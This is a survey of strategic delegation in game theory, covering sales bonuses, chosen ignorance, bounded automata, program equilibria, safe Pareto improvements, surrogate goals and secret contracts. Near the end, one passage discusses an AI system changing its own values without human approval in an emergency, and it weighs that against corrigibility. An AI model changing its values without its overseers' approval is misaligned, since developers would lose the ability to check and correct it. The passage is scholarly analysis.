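A delegate can also ignore differences between situations. In *Rule Rationality*, Heller and Winter (2015) give the example of a chain store that refuses a late return even in exceptional circumstances because "it is against our policy". In one of their models, two players face one of two games with equal probability. In both games, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 9.5 in the first game and 8.5 in the second.

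Players who can tell the games apart will both defect in the first, so they average at most 5. Players who cannot tell them apart would average 9 by defecting against a cooperator, which is no better than cooperating. They can therefore cooperate in both games and get 9 every time. Heller and Winter found that this advantage disappears if a player's rule is completely hidden from the opponent.

### Experiments on chosen ignorance

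Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people would give up information to improve their bargaining position. Their 254 participants played 15 rounds in which two players, A and B, divided 100 points. A made a demand, and then B did. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player got what they asked for. Otherwise, both got nothing.

In the main version, B first chose whether to see A's demand before making its own, and A learned what B had chosen. If B will see the demand, A can in theory demand 99 and leave B to choose between 1 point and nothing. If B won't see it, A cannot force that choice on B, and an even split is the obvious outcome.

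The share of B players who refused to look rose from under 40 per cent in the first round to over 85 per cent by the end. When A could not learn B's choice, only 18 per cent refused on average. The table gives B's average points per round.

| | B looked | B did not look |
|---|---|---|
| A knew B's choice | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| A did not know B's choice | 33.7 | 21.4 |

B gained 15 points by not seeing A's demand if A knew this, but lost 12 if A could not tell. A players who knew whether B had looked averaged about 46 points either way, because more deals failed when B looked. B players who could see the demand often preferred nothing to a bad deal. In a version where B always saw it, 70 per cent of them made the deal fail when A demanded 80. This willingness to punish helps explain why A players demanded far less than 99 even when they knew B would see the demand.

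Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, studied bargaining in which one side may not know what the other stands to get. A proposer chose between an offer that gave her €6 and one that gave her €4. Chance determined whether the responder would get €1 from the first offer and €5 from the second, or the reverse. The responder always knew which payoffs applied, and could reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

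The conflict arises when the proposer's better offer gives the responder only €1. The table shows how many responders were willing to accept it.

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Share accepting €1 |
|---|---|
| She had the information automatically | 69% |
| She could not get the information | 94% |
| She chose to find out | 40% |
| She chose not to find out | 58% |
| She tried to find out and succeeded | 40% |
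| She was ignorant, perhaps by choice and perhaps not | 68% |

Proposers who could not get the information earned €5.69 on average, compared with €5.19 for those who got it automatically. The evidence that people can gain by choosing ignorance is weaker. Only 12 responders faced a proposer who had plainly chosen not to know, so the gap between 58 and 40 per cent could easily be due to chance. The gain from ignorance was clearer when the proposer might have been uninformed by accident.

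Conrads and Irlenbusch regard their results as support for Schelling, but the mechanism seems different. Ignorance made the proposer less to blame for her offer but no more committed to it, since the offer was final whether or not she was informed. A principal could benefit from this by sending a delegate who really doesn't know how badly the other side will do.

Responders can choose ignorance too, as people do in *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers*. A responder who doesn't know how much the proposer is keeping can't reject the split as unfair, so she doesn't lose money by rejecting it in anger. But the risk of an angry rejection also deters low offers. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which bargainers offered less when they knew their opponent didn't know how much there was to divide. Ignorance therefore helps a delegate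 who would otherwise have given in to a harsh demand, but hurts one who would have rejected it.

### Delegates who are wrong

A delegate's overconfidence can give the principal a commitment advantage. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, showed that a trader who overrates his own information may earn more than a rational rival, and more than he would if he were rational. Overconfidence works like a commitment to high output in the quantity game.

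As a simplified example, suppose two funds both learn that a share is worth 30 cents more than its price, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by 1 cent. If both managers are rational, each buys 10,000 shares and makes $1,000. Suppose instead that one fund hires a manager who believes the share is worth 37.5 cents more than its price, and the other manager knows he believes this. The overconfident manager buys 15,000 shares. His rival expects these larger purchases to push the price up further, so he buys only 7,500. The overconfident manager's fund makes $1,125 and the other makes about $560.

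If both funds choose the best bias for their managers, both managers believe the share is worth 36 cents more than its price. Each buys 12,000 shares and makes $720. Kyle and Wang likewise found that, under some conditions, the funds face a prisoner's dilemma and both hire overconfident managers.

*Overconfidence and Market Performance* contrasts Kyle and Wang's view with the argument, which goes back at least to Armen Alchian in 1950, that irrational traders earn less than rational ones and so either learn or are replaced by them. In the example, competition would not remove the overconfident manager, since he earns twice as much as his rational rival. Learning is the greater threat, because his fund loses its advantage if he realizes that the share is worth only 30 cents more.

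### Delegates who cannot work out the clever reply

*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) describes a version of Chicken in which two players each decide whether to find the factors of a large number. A player who does gets 1. If only one player does, the other gets 3, and if neither does, both lose 10.

Suppose player 1's computer is too slow to factor the number, and player 2 has a fast one. Player 2 has to do the work, so player 1 gets 3. If someone gives player 1 a fast computer, there is another equilibrium in which player 1 does the work and gets 1. Seeman concludes that player 1 would refuse the free computer. The old equilibrium still exists, so the computer might do no harm. But in another of Seeman's games, a subsidy for one of player 1's moves cuts his payoff from 3 to 0 in the only equilibrium, because player 2 now knows that he will make that move.

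Limited reasoning can also help when the same players meet repeatedly. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning and one who can use only a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine's current state determines its move, and the rival's move determines its next state.

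Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The following automaton has three states.

| State | Its move | If the rival cooperates | If the rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Go to state 2 | Go to state 3 |
| 2 | Defect | Go to state 1 | Stay in state 2 |
| 3 | Defect | Go to state 2 | Stay in state 3 |

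A rival who always cooperates gets 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5. If he defects whenever the automaton cooperates, he gets 4 but then has to cooperate for two rounds, earning 0 in each, before it cooperates again, so he averages only 1.33. If he always defects, he soon gets 1 a round. His best plan is to cooperate every time, even though the automaton defects every second round. The automaton then averages 3.5, more than the 3 it would get if both sides always cooperated.

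Gilboa and Samet proved that an unbounded player facing an automaton has a dominant strategy, which is in effect to work out which automaton he faces and then play the best reply to it. In some games the weaker player can exploit this to "blackmail" him. The unbounded player might win fairer terms from an intelligent opponent by refusing to cooperate, but an automaton has no better terms to offer, so he only loses money by refusing. A principal could therefore gain by sending a simple machine, and a firm might lose such an advantage by replacing a simple learning algorithm with a stronger AI model.

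Gilboa and Samet's result requires an automaton that can get from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that without this condition an automaton could be "vengeful" and punish the rival forever for one early move. The rival could then ruin his prospects while still learning what he faced.

Finding out can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe automata that defect until the rival plays a particular sequence of moves. Whatever method the rival uses, some automaton with 21 states can hold him to a payoff of 1 or less for more than a million rounds. Such a machine would be useless for blackmail, because the rival has to discover the terms before he can accept them.

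When both delegates are limited, both principals may gain. If two players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds, the standard argument is that they will defect in the last round, then also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes a result that cooperation becomes an equilibrium if both players are automata with at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. Such automata cannot count to the end of the game, so they cannot carry out the plans on which the argument depends.

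### The price of a limited delegate

Limiting a delegate's authority can prevent good concessions as well as bad ones. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and an agent with full authority would end up paying $18,000. An agent who can pay no more than $16,000 doubles the buyer's gain from $2,000 to $4,000 if the seller accepts that price, but loses the house if she needs more. The limit is worth imposing only if the seller is more likely than not to accept $16,000. If she has sent an agent who cannot take less than $19,000, there will be no sale.

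The other side may also doubt that the weakness is real. Seeman argues that people sometimes pretend to be less able than they are, because others then expect less of them. The best delegate would seem ignorant but secretly be well informed. Seeman cites a proof by Abraham Neyman that extra information cannot hurt a player in equilibrium if the others don't know he has it. A sensible rival will suspect a pretence, which is why Schelling thought that genuine ignorance might be more convincing. But if the rival doesn't believe the ignorance is genuine and commits himself to his threat, both sides lose.

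### When a more capable delegate is better

Limits have no commitment value in a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Seeman proved that in a two-player game of this kind, improving a player's payoff for every combination of moves can never leave him worse off in equilibrium. The opponent was already doing as much harm as possible, so the improvement could not provoke more.

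Gilboa and Samet's automaton loses its power in such games as well. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one of them wins whenever the coins match. Fortnow and Whang showed that if this player is clever and faces an automaton that makes no random choices, they can fairly quickly learn enough about it to win every round from then on.

More capability does not always bring more success. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, found that when two large automata play a repeated game of pure conflict, one can gain almost nothing from being much larger than the other, for instance the square of its size. But *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) describes a game with equilibria in which the player with more computing power wins.

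A more capable delegate is also better when both sides want the same outcome. Heller and Winter found that if every game has one outcome that is best for both players, the players can do better by telling the games apart than in any equilibrium where their rules make them ignore differences that matter. For instance, two rescue teams searching for the same lost walker gain nothing from a commitment against each other, and each would want the other to have the best map.

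## The case for delegates that cooperate with each other

Sales bonuses hurt both owners in the quantity game, but those owners could reward only profit and sales. Fershtman and Judd, who had analysed those bonuses, later found with Kalai that other contracts can reverse the result. Their 1991 paper, *Observable Contracts*, showed that if everyone can see the contracts, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome of a game the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one example.

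### Pay that stops rising at a target

*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) describes contracts in which a manager's pay rises with the firm's profit up to a target and then stays flat. The target is the profit the firm would earn if the two firms maximised their joint profit.

In the quantity example, joint profit is highest when each firm produces 25 units and earns 1,250. A profit-maximising manager whose rival produced 25 would expand to 37.5 units, raising the firm's profit to 1,406. If the manager's pay stops rising once profit reaches 1,250, a manager who produces 25 already gets the highest possible pay and has no reason to expand.

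An owner also gains nothing by switching to a more aggressive contract. The two firms can earn at most 2,500 together, so if firm 2 reaches its target of 1,250, firm 1 can earn at most 1,250. If firm 1's aggression pushes firm 2 below the target, firm 2's manager is again paid more for each extra bit of profit, and so maximises profit. Firm 1 can then earn at most what a Stackelberg leader would, which is also 1,250.

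Each owner therefore earns 1,250 instead of the 800 they would earn under sales bonuses. Customers pay 70 a unit instead of 40, and consumer surplus falls from 3,200 to 1,250.

This works only if the rival can see the contracts and the owners cannot secretly change them. The managers must also settle on the equilibrium where each produces 25 units. Both would prefer it because they both get full pay only at that output, but they could remain at 33.3 units each because neither can reach the target alone.

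Merzoni adds that the result would not hold under moral hazard, where owners cannot check whether managers are working hard or choosing well. A target contract pays the same for a wide range of actions. For instance, if firm 2 produced only 20 units, firm 1's manager would get full pay for any output between about 21 and 59.

*Observable Contracts as Commitments* (Katz, 2006) avoided this problem by letting each contract depend on the other. Merzoni gets a similar result without such an open agreement to collude. In his model, each manager accepts a contract that pays as much as he could earn elsewhere only if the firms collude. If one owner then makes her manager more aggressive, the other firm's manager can expect to earn less than that, so he demands a new contract before production starts. Both firms then rewrite their contracts and end up with the usual sales bonuses, so the first owner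 gains nothing from the change.

### Many equilibria

Polo and Tedeschi point out in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* that an owner who ties pay to the rival's profit as well as to sales can choose the slope of the manager's reaction curve.

Suppose each manager in the quantity example wants to maximise revenue minus four times the firm's cost, minus five thirds of the rival's profit. The extra weight on cost makes managers produce less, and the penalty on the rival's profit makes each of them add a third of a unit for every unit the rival adds. Each firm produces 30 units and earns 1,200. Neither owner wants a more aggressive manager, because the rival's manager would respond by producing more.

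The same kind of contract can support a much worse result. If managers maximise revenue plus twice the firm's cost plus five ninths of the rival's profit, each firm produces 45 units and earns only 450. Again, neither owner can do better by changing only their own manager's contract.

Polo and Tedeschi proved that any outcome can be an equilibrium under delegation if it gives each principal at least what she could guarantee herself. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after an older one about repeated games. Principals can therefore avoid mutual harm, but the result gives them no reason to expect cooperation rather than one of the many other equilibria. The sales-bonus model predicts a single outcome only because it allows so few contracts.

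### Why conditional promises are hard to define

A simpler contract would tell a delegate to cooperate if the other side has committed itself to cooperate. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that such conditional promises can be impossible to keep together, or can leave the outcome undetermined. Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. They can't both keep the promise, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, if both players promise to match the other's move, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome keeps both promises.

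Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, proved that players cannot have every possible rule for responding to each other's rules, so the problem is not only careless wording. From any list of such rules, we can construct a new rule that defects against every listed rule that cooperates with itself, and cooperates with every listed rule that defects against itself. The new rule responds to each listed rule differently from how that rule responds to itself, so it cannot already be on the list.

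Kalai and his co-authors solve the problem by restricting what a commitment can depend on. Each player chooses a device, such as an agent or an advertisement, from a fixed set. The device responds to the rival's choice of device, not to the action that the rival's device takes. The shops could thus promise to undercut each other's posted price, so that if both post $500, both charge $450.

Their example of a divorce shows how this can produce cooperation. Each spouse can handle the case without a lawyer, hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than either alternative, whatever the other spouse does. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle cooperatively.

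Some games need a lottery as well. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the work by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, gives an example in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. If both enter, each gets 1. If only one enters, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. They would do best to draw lots for who enters, which gives each an average of 5. Each firm submits a plan to draw lots, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback instruction to enter. If the plans match, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum decides who enters. Neither firm can bias the draw as long as the other picks its number at random. If the plans differ, the fallbacks apply, so a firm that abandons the plan gets at most 1.

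With devices like these, every outcome that gives both players at least what they could guarantee themselves is possible in equilibrium. The commitments are voluntary, since a player can always decline to use a device. But the firms still have to submit the same plan, and the theorem does not cover how they would come to choose it.

Delegates can cooperate without knowing everything about each other. Wärneryd showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma even if each player sees only which broad class the other's rule belongs to. The relevant information is how the other player plans to treat a cooperator.

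### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied delegates that are computer programs. Each principal submits a program that reads the other principal's program before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither principal would gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program, known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma that the three-state automaton played, two principals who submit CliqueBot get 3 each. If one switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the one who switched gets at most 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to four works, the earliest from 1984.

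CliqueBot is fragile, because one extra space in the code would make two otherwise identical programs defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses a more robust program called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. But it is also an equilibrium for both principals to submit programs that always defect.

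A program can also predict its rival by running it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If the probability is one in ten, a program that always defects gets 4 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.3, while two copies of the simulating program get 3 each. This method suits programs whose code is hard to interpret. With three players, though, each simulation may start two more, so the number of simulations can grow very quickly.

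Human institutions can imitate these programs with legal contracts that refer to each other. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, proved a folk theorem for such contracts under complete information. With private information, the contracts can support fewer outcomes.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Both players in a prisoner's dilemma expect to defect if they make no deal, so both can see that cooperation would be better. But in the island crisis, each state might expect the other to yield. Each then hopes to get 10 and will refuse a coin toss, which is worth only 5 on average.

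In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for changes to the delegates' instructions that leave every principal at least as well off, however the delegates would have played the original game. The principals can accept such a change, called a safe Pareto improvement, without agreeing on who would have won.

In the main example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. If both send armies, the payoffs are as follows.

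| | Country 2 demands the desert | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands the desert | −3 each (war) | Country 1 gets 2, country 2 gets 0 |
| Country 1 refrains | Country 1 gets 0, country 2 gets 2 | 1 each |

If neither country raises an army, the payoffs are the same except that rival demands do no harm and leave each country with 1. But a country with an army can invade one without, in which case the invader gets 5 and its victim gets −5, so both raise armies.

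The two parliaments can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if its payoff were −3. They could, for example, fine the representatives for such a clash. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one. The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. When those demands clash, the countries now have a harmless quarrel instead of a war.

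If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments can accept the deal without knowing these figures, because it helps them whenever there would have been a war and otherwise changes nothing. These delegates are given different goals from their principals to make the consequences of the rival's behaviour less harmful while keeping that behaviour the same, whereas Schelling's thug is meant to change it.

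The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the rival does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. This is more plausible if the fine is real, because a delegate who faces no penalty for a quarrel they know is harmless may demand more.

Sometimes one principal can make the improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal it, so the second guards it, and both get less done. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and change how the robot values its remaining options, so that it chooses between projects just as it would if it could steal. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource.

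### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless target that a principal gives a delegate so that others threaten it instead of something the principal values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a guide to work on the subject by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk.

Suppose a blackmailer threatens to burn down a shop worth 100 unless the owner pays 20. If nine threats in ten end in payment and one in ten ends in a fire, each threat costs the owner 28 on average. The owner then hands the negotiations to a program designed to treat the bursting of a certain red balloon as slightly worse than the loss of the shop. The blackmailer threatens the balloon instead, and the program pays about as often as before, so the blackmailer collects about as much. When talks fail, the owner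 loses only a balloon, so the average cost of a threat falls to 18.

The program must really care about the balloon, and the blackmailer must believe that it does. If he thinks the owner will step in and refuse to pay to protect a balloon, he will threaten the shop instead.

### Why a principal might refuse

The surrogate goal may lead to more threats, because bursting a balloon is safer for the blackmailer than burning down a shop, which is a serious crime. If the blackmailer made more than about 1.56 times as many threats as before, the shop's owner would be worse off with the surrogate goal.

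DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes this as a general problem, since a party that expects conflict to do little harm may demand more. DiGiovanni suggests that a party should agree to an improvement only if the other side makes the same demands it would have made had the party refused. That is hard to check because the party has to know how the other side would have responded to a refusal that never happened. It may be possible to learn this by reading the other side's program, but usually not by watching how the program behaves.

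The order of commitments matters too. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of the same resource, and each sees the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may commit before either learns that their demands are incompatible.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) propose programs that "renegotiate" when their original demands would clash. Under certain conditions, this leaves each party no worse off than if it had fully conceded. If both demanded 60 per cent, for example, each would get at least 40 per cent. But a party that is sure of 40 per cent has less reason to lower its demand. In a later agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the programs needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

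The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If one proposal gives most of the savings from avoiding war to country 1 and another gives most to country 2, the countries have a new bargaining problem, though failing to solve it leaves them no worse off than before.

### Recent replies

Some newer proposals require less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements that rely on promises whose breach would be visible afterwards, such as promises to disarm. A principal can check such a promise without reading the rival delegate's instructions, but it must have some way to punish a breach.

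Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players make payments to each other or to outsiders. In their game of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players' combined payoff is −18 if both dare and crash, and 6 in every other outcome.

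The players agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and that they won't actually crash whatever they write. They then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff that the written moves would have brought. If both wrote "dare", each must end up with −9, which leaves a surplus of 24 for an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, as in the mixed equilibrium, that right is worth two thirds. The players split the price the outsider pays, which raises their combined average payoff from 5.33 to 6. They must not learn the price before they write, and the outsider must have no influence over what they write.

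Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common but tended to make them harder to agree on, because the players could haggle over how to share the gain. Changing the delegates' goals, as in the desert example, tended to produce easier bargaining problems.

For AI agents, a surrogate goal may conflict with corrigibility. DiGiovanni warns that an AI system forbidden by its developers to change its values without human approval could not adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human could be reached. He suggests an exception for such cases, but a developer might reasonably refuse to let a system change its own values just when nobody can check its judgement. Giving the system its surrogate goal before deployment would avoid this risk, though the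 developer would then have to foresee what rivals might threaten.

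## The objection that secret or revocable instructions commit no one

Firm 1's sales bonus raised its profit from 1,111 to 1,250 because firm 2 saw the contract and cut its output to 25 units. But most contracts are private. If firm 2 can't see the bonus, firm 1's owner has a reason not to pay it, so firm 2 has reason to suspect that it won't be paid.

### How secrecy undoes the bonus

If firm 2 believes the bonus is in place and produces 25 units, firm 1's owner can earn 1,406 instead of 1,250 by secretly telling her manager to maximise profit and produce 37.5. Firm 2 can work this out, so it expects 37.5 units and plans to produce 31.25, in which case the owner would want 34.4, and so on. Firm 2's expectation matches what the owner wants only at 33.3 units, so each firm earns 1,111, as if nobody had delegated.

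Katz (1991) generalized the argument in *Game-Playing Agents*. A rival who cannot see the contract cannot respond to it, so the principal has to take the rival's choice as given. Her best contract makes the delegate do what she would have done herself. The rival expects this and chooses the best response to it. Both choices are then best responses under the principals' own goals, so they form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Secret delegation therefore leads to the same Nash outcomes as no delegation.

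This is a serious problem for the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, in which managers choose at the same time and there is normally only one equilibrium. The owners in these models might welcome secrecy, though, because it frees them from a prisoner's dilemma. If both firms pay sales bonuses and produce 40 units each, each owner earns 800, but either can secretly drop the bonus and earn 900. Both therefore drop it, and each earns 1,111.

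When firms compete on price, secrecy hurts the owners instead. Neither firm can trust the other to keep its soft manager, because secretly undercutting would raise a firm's profit from 1,481 to 1,488. Both therefore earn 1,422, the same as they would without delegates.

In *Contests with Bilateral Delegation*, Baik and Kim (2014) compared secret and visible contracts in contests where each side hires a delegate to win a prize, as two litigants might hire lawyers. Secrecy narrowed the gap between the rewards the two sides promised their delegates for winning.

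### Bonuses that the rival can guess

Katz's result requires everyone to know that some contract solves the ordinary agency problems, such as getting the delegate to work hard and sharing risk with him. It also requires the principal and the delegate to have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, a term that the principal includes only to deal with the agency problem can also commit the delegate against rivals.

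For example, suppose everyone in the industry knows that firm 1's manager will neglect his work unless he gets a bonus of 5 per unit sold, and that no other contract will do. Firm 2 does not need to see the contract, because it knows that the owner has to pay the bonus. It expects the manager to act as if each unit cost 15 instead of 20. Firm 1 then produces 36.7 units, firm 2 produces 31.7, and firm 1 earns 1,161. The owner has gained 50 from a bonus she had to pay anyway. But she cannot choose its size strategically, because firm 2 expects only the bonus needed to make the manager work.

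### Why hire someone who changes nothing?

A rival often knows who it is dealing with without knowing the terms of that person's contract. Koçkesen and Ok (2004), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argued that this can be enough for delegation to give a commitment advantage. In Katz's model the principal always uses a delegate, so the rival learns nothing from meeting one. Koçkesen and Ok let one principal choose whether to hire a delegate, and let the rival see that choice.

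Their main example is an ultimatum game. A proposer makes a low or a high offer, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, the low offer gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, and the high offer gives the proposer 1 and the responder 5. If she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who decides for herself will accept the low offer, so the proposer makes it.

Suppose only the responder can hire a delegate, and doing so costs her 1, including his pay. A tough contract pays him for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays him for accepting either. If the proposer could see the contract, the responder would choose the tough one, the proposer would make the high offer, and the responder would keep 4. If the proposer can see that there is a delegate but can't see his contract, there are two kinds of equilibrium.

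In one kind, the responder hires nobody and gets 1. She has no reason to hire a delegate if the proposer would make him the same low offer, and the proposer would do so if he thought there was at least a one-in-five chance that the contract was weak. In the other kind, she hires a delegate and gives him the tough contract at least four times in five, so the proposer makes the high offer.

Katz's argument does not rule out the second kind of equilibrium, because the responder gains nothing by secretly switching to the weak contract. Under either contract, the proposer makes the high offer and the delegate accepts it for the same pay. The contracts differ only in how the delegate would respond to a low offer, which the proposer never makes. A sales bonus, by contrast, changes how much the manager produces whatever the rival does, so the owner can always gain by dropping it.

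Koçkesen and Ok reject the equilibrium in which the responder hires no delegate because it depends on the proposer holding a strange belief. If a delegate turns up unexpectedly, he must think that the responder may well have paid for one on a weak contract. But a delegate on a weak contract would accept the same low offer that she could have accepted herself for free. The proposer should conclude that she expects to gain from hiring, which makes sense only if the contract is tough and she expects him to raise his offer in response. He then makes the high offer, and she hires the delegate because she expects him to do so.

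The proposer might instead think that the responder has made a mistake. Koçkesen and Ok accept that this reading may be better in some settings, but they find it unlikely here because hiring someone takes time, money and thought. A bigger difficulty in practice is that principals hire delegates for many other reasons. People hire lawyers because lawyers know the law, and shareholders hire managers because thousands of scattered owners cannot run a company themselves. A rival who sees that a delegate has been hired therefore learns little about how tough the delegate's instructions are.

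The argument also depends on one side moving after the other. In the quantity example, where the firms choose at the same time, secret delegation still has no effect. But if firm 1 moves first and produces 50 units, and firm 2 follows with 25, firm 2 could gain from delegating secretly. It could hire a manager whose secret contract makes him flood the market unless firm 1 keeps to 25 units. If firm 1 expects this, it produces 25, the manager produces 37.5, and firm 2 earns 1,406 instead of 625. Firm 1 needs no delegate, since the 1,250 it earns by producing 50 units is already the most it can earn in any equilibrium where firm 2 responds in its own interest to firm 1's actual output.

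When a simultaneous game has several equilibria, a visible decision to hire a delegate can help to select one. Koçkesen and Ok give the example of two people who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If one of them can hire a delegate cheaply, the two people's reasoning leads them to that person's favourite event, sometimes without a delegate being hired.

All this assumes that only one side can delegate. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, Koçkesen's 2007 sequel, lets both sides sign secret contracts, which weakens the predictions. Koçkesen and Ok mention that if both players in the ultimatum game can delegate, there is an equilibrium in which each decides at random whether to do so. More generally, when both hire delegates, the possible outcomes include every Nash equilibrium in which each side gets more than it could guarantee itself. Some of these are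 better for both principals than playing in person, but nothing ensures that they will reach one.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also found that a principal can gain from a delegate whose contract nobody else sees, even when she could have played the game herself. Whether she gains depends on whether she gives the delegate a pay scheme or a strategy to follow, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the rival is to find out about the contract. In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer makes the low offer whenever he hasn't learned the terms. A tough delegate then brings the responder 5 when the contract leaks and nothing otherwise. If hiring him costs 1, she does better with him than alone when the contract leaks more than 40% of the time. A principal might therefore want a contract that leaks easily.

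### A rival who sees imperfectly

Rivals often get their information from rumours, press reports and former employees, sources that are usually but not always right. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slightly unreliable information can destroy the advantage of moving first.

In his example, a leader decides whether to expand, and a follower then decides whether to hold back. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

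| | Follower holds back | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader does not expand | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, she holds back when he expands and competes when he doesn't, so he expands and gets 5. If she can't see his choice at all, not expanding is better for him whatever she does, and he gets 4.

Suppose that her report is right 99 per cent of the time. If she is certain that he expands, she will dismiss a report that he hasn't as an error and hold back anyway. But then he can skip the expansion and get 6, so there is no equilibrium in which he always expands. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which he never expands and she ignores the reports, as if she had none. The same objection applies to a delegate's contract. If firm 2 is sure that firm 1 pays a sales bonus, it will dismiss any report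 that firm 1 has dropped the bonus, which gives firm 1 a reason to drop it.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. In the example, there is an equilibrium in which the leader expands 99 per cent of the time. A report that he has not expanded is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower takes it seriously. She competes about half the time when she gets one, which is just enough to deter him from skipping the expansion more often. He averages 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. They also proposed a theory of how players choose among equilibria, which selects this one.

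Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria for different levels of report accuracy and found that an equilibrium with a high chance of commitment exists as long as reports are right at least 75 per cent of the time. For games with more than two players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that small errors in observing commitments leave at least one of the original commitment outcomes almost unchanged, except in games with unusual coincidences among the payoffs.

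Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran a similar game with 20 pairs of students at each level of accuracy. By the fifth round, 14 of the 20 leaders committed when followers saw their choice perfectly, 19 when the signal was 99 per cent accurate, and 14 when it was 90 per cent accurate. In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, no leader would commit when the signal is imperfect. However, these leaders were committing to an action, and a delegate's contract is harder to read than a choice between left and right.

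A cost of observing the leader is harder to overcome than an unreliable report. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard models of quantity and price competition, even a small cost makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could see nothing. A follower who is sure what she will find has no reason to pay to look, and once the leader knows she isn't looking, he has no reason to keep his commitment. Commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. Uncertainty about the leader's costs or aims should also help, because followers then have something to learn by looking.

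### Rewriting the contract

Even a contract that everyone sees may not last. Suppose the proposer in the ultimatum game sees the tough contract and makes the low offer anyway. If the delegate follows his instructions and rejects it, the responder gets nothing. If he accepts, he and the responder have an extra 1 to share, so they should agree to cancel the contract and split the gain. The proposer can foresee this, so the tough contract does not deter him from making the low offer.

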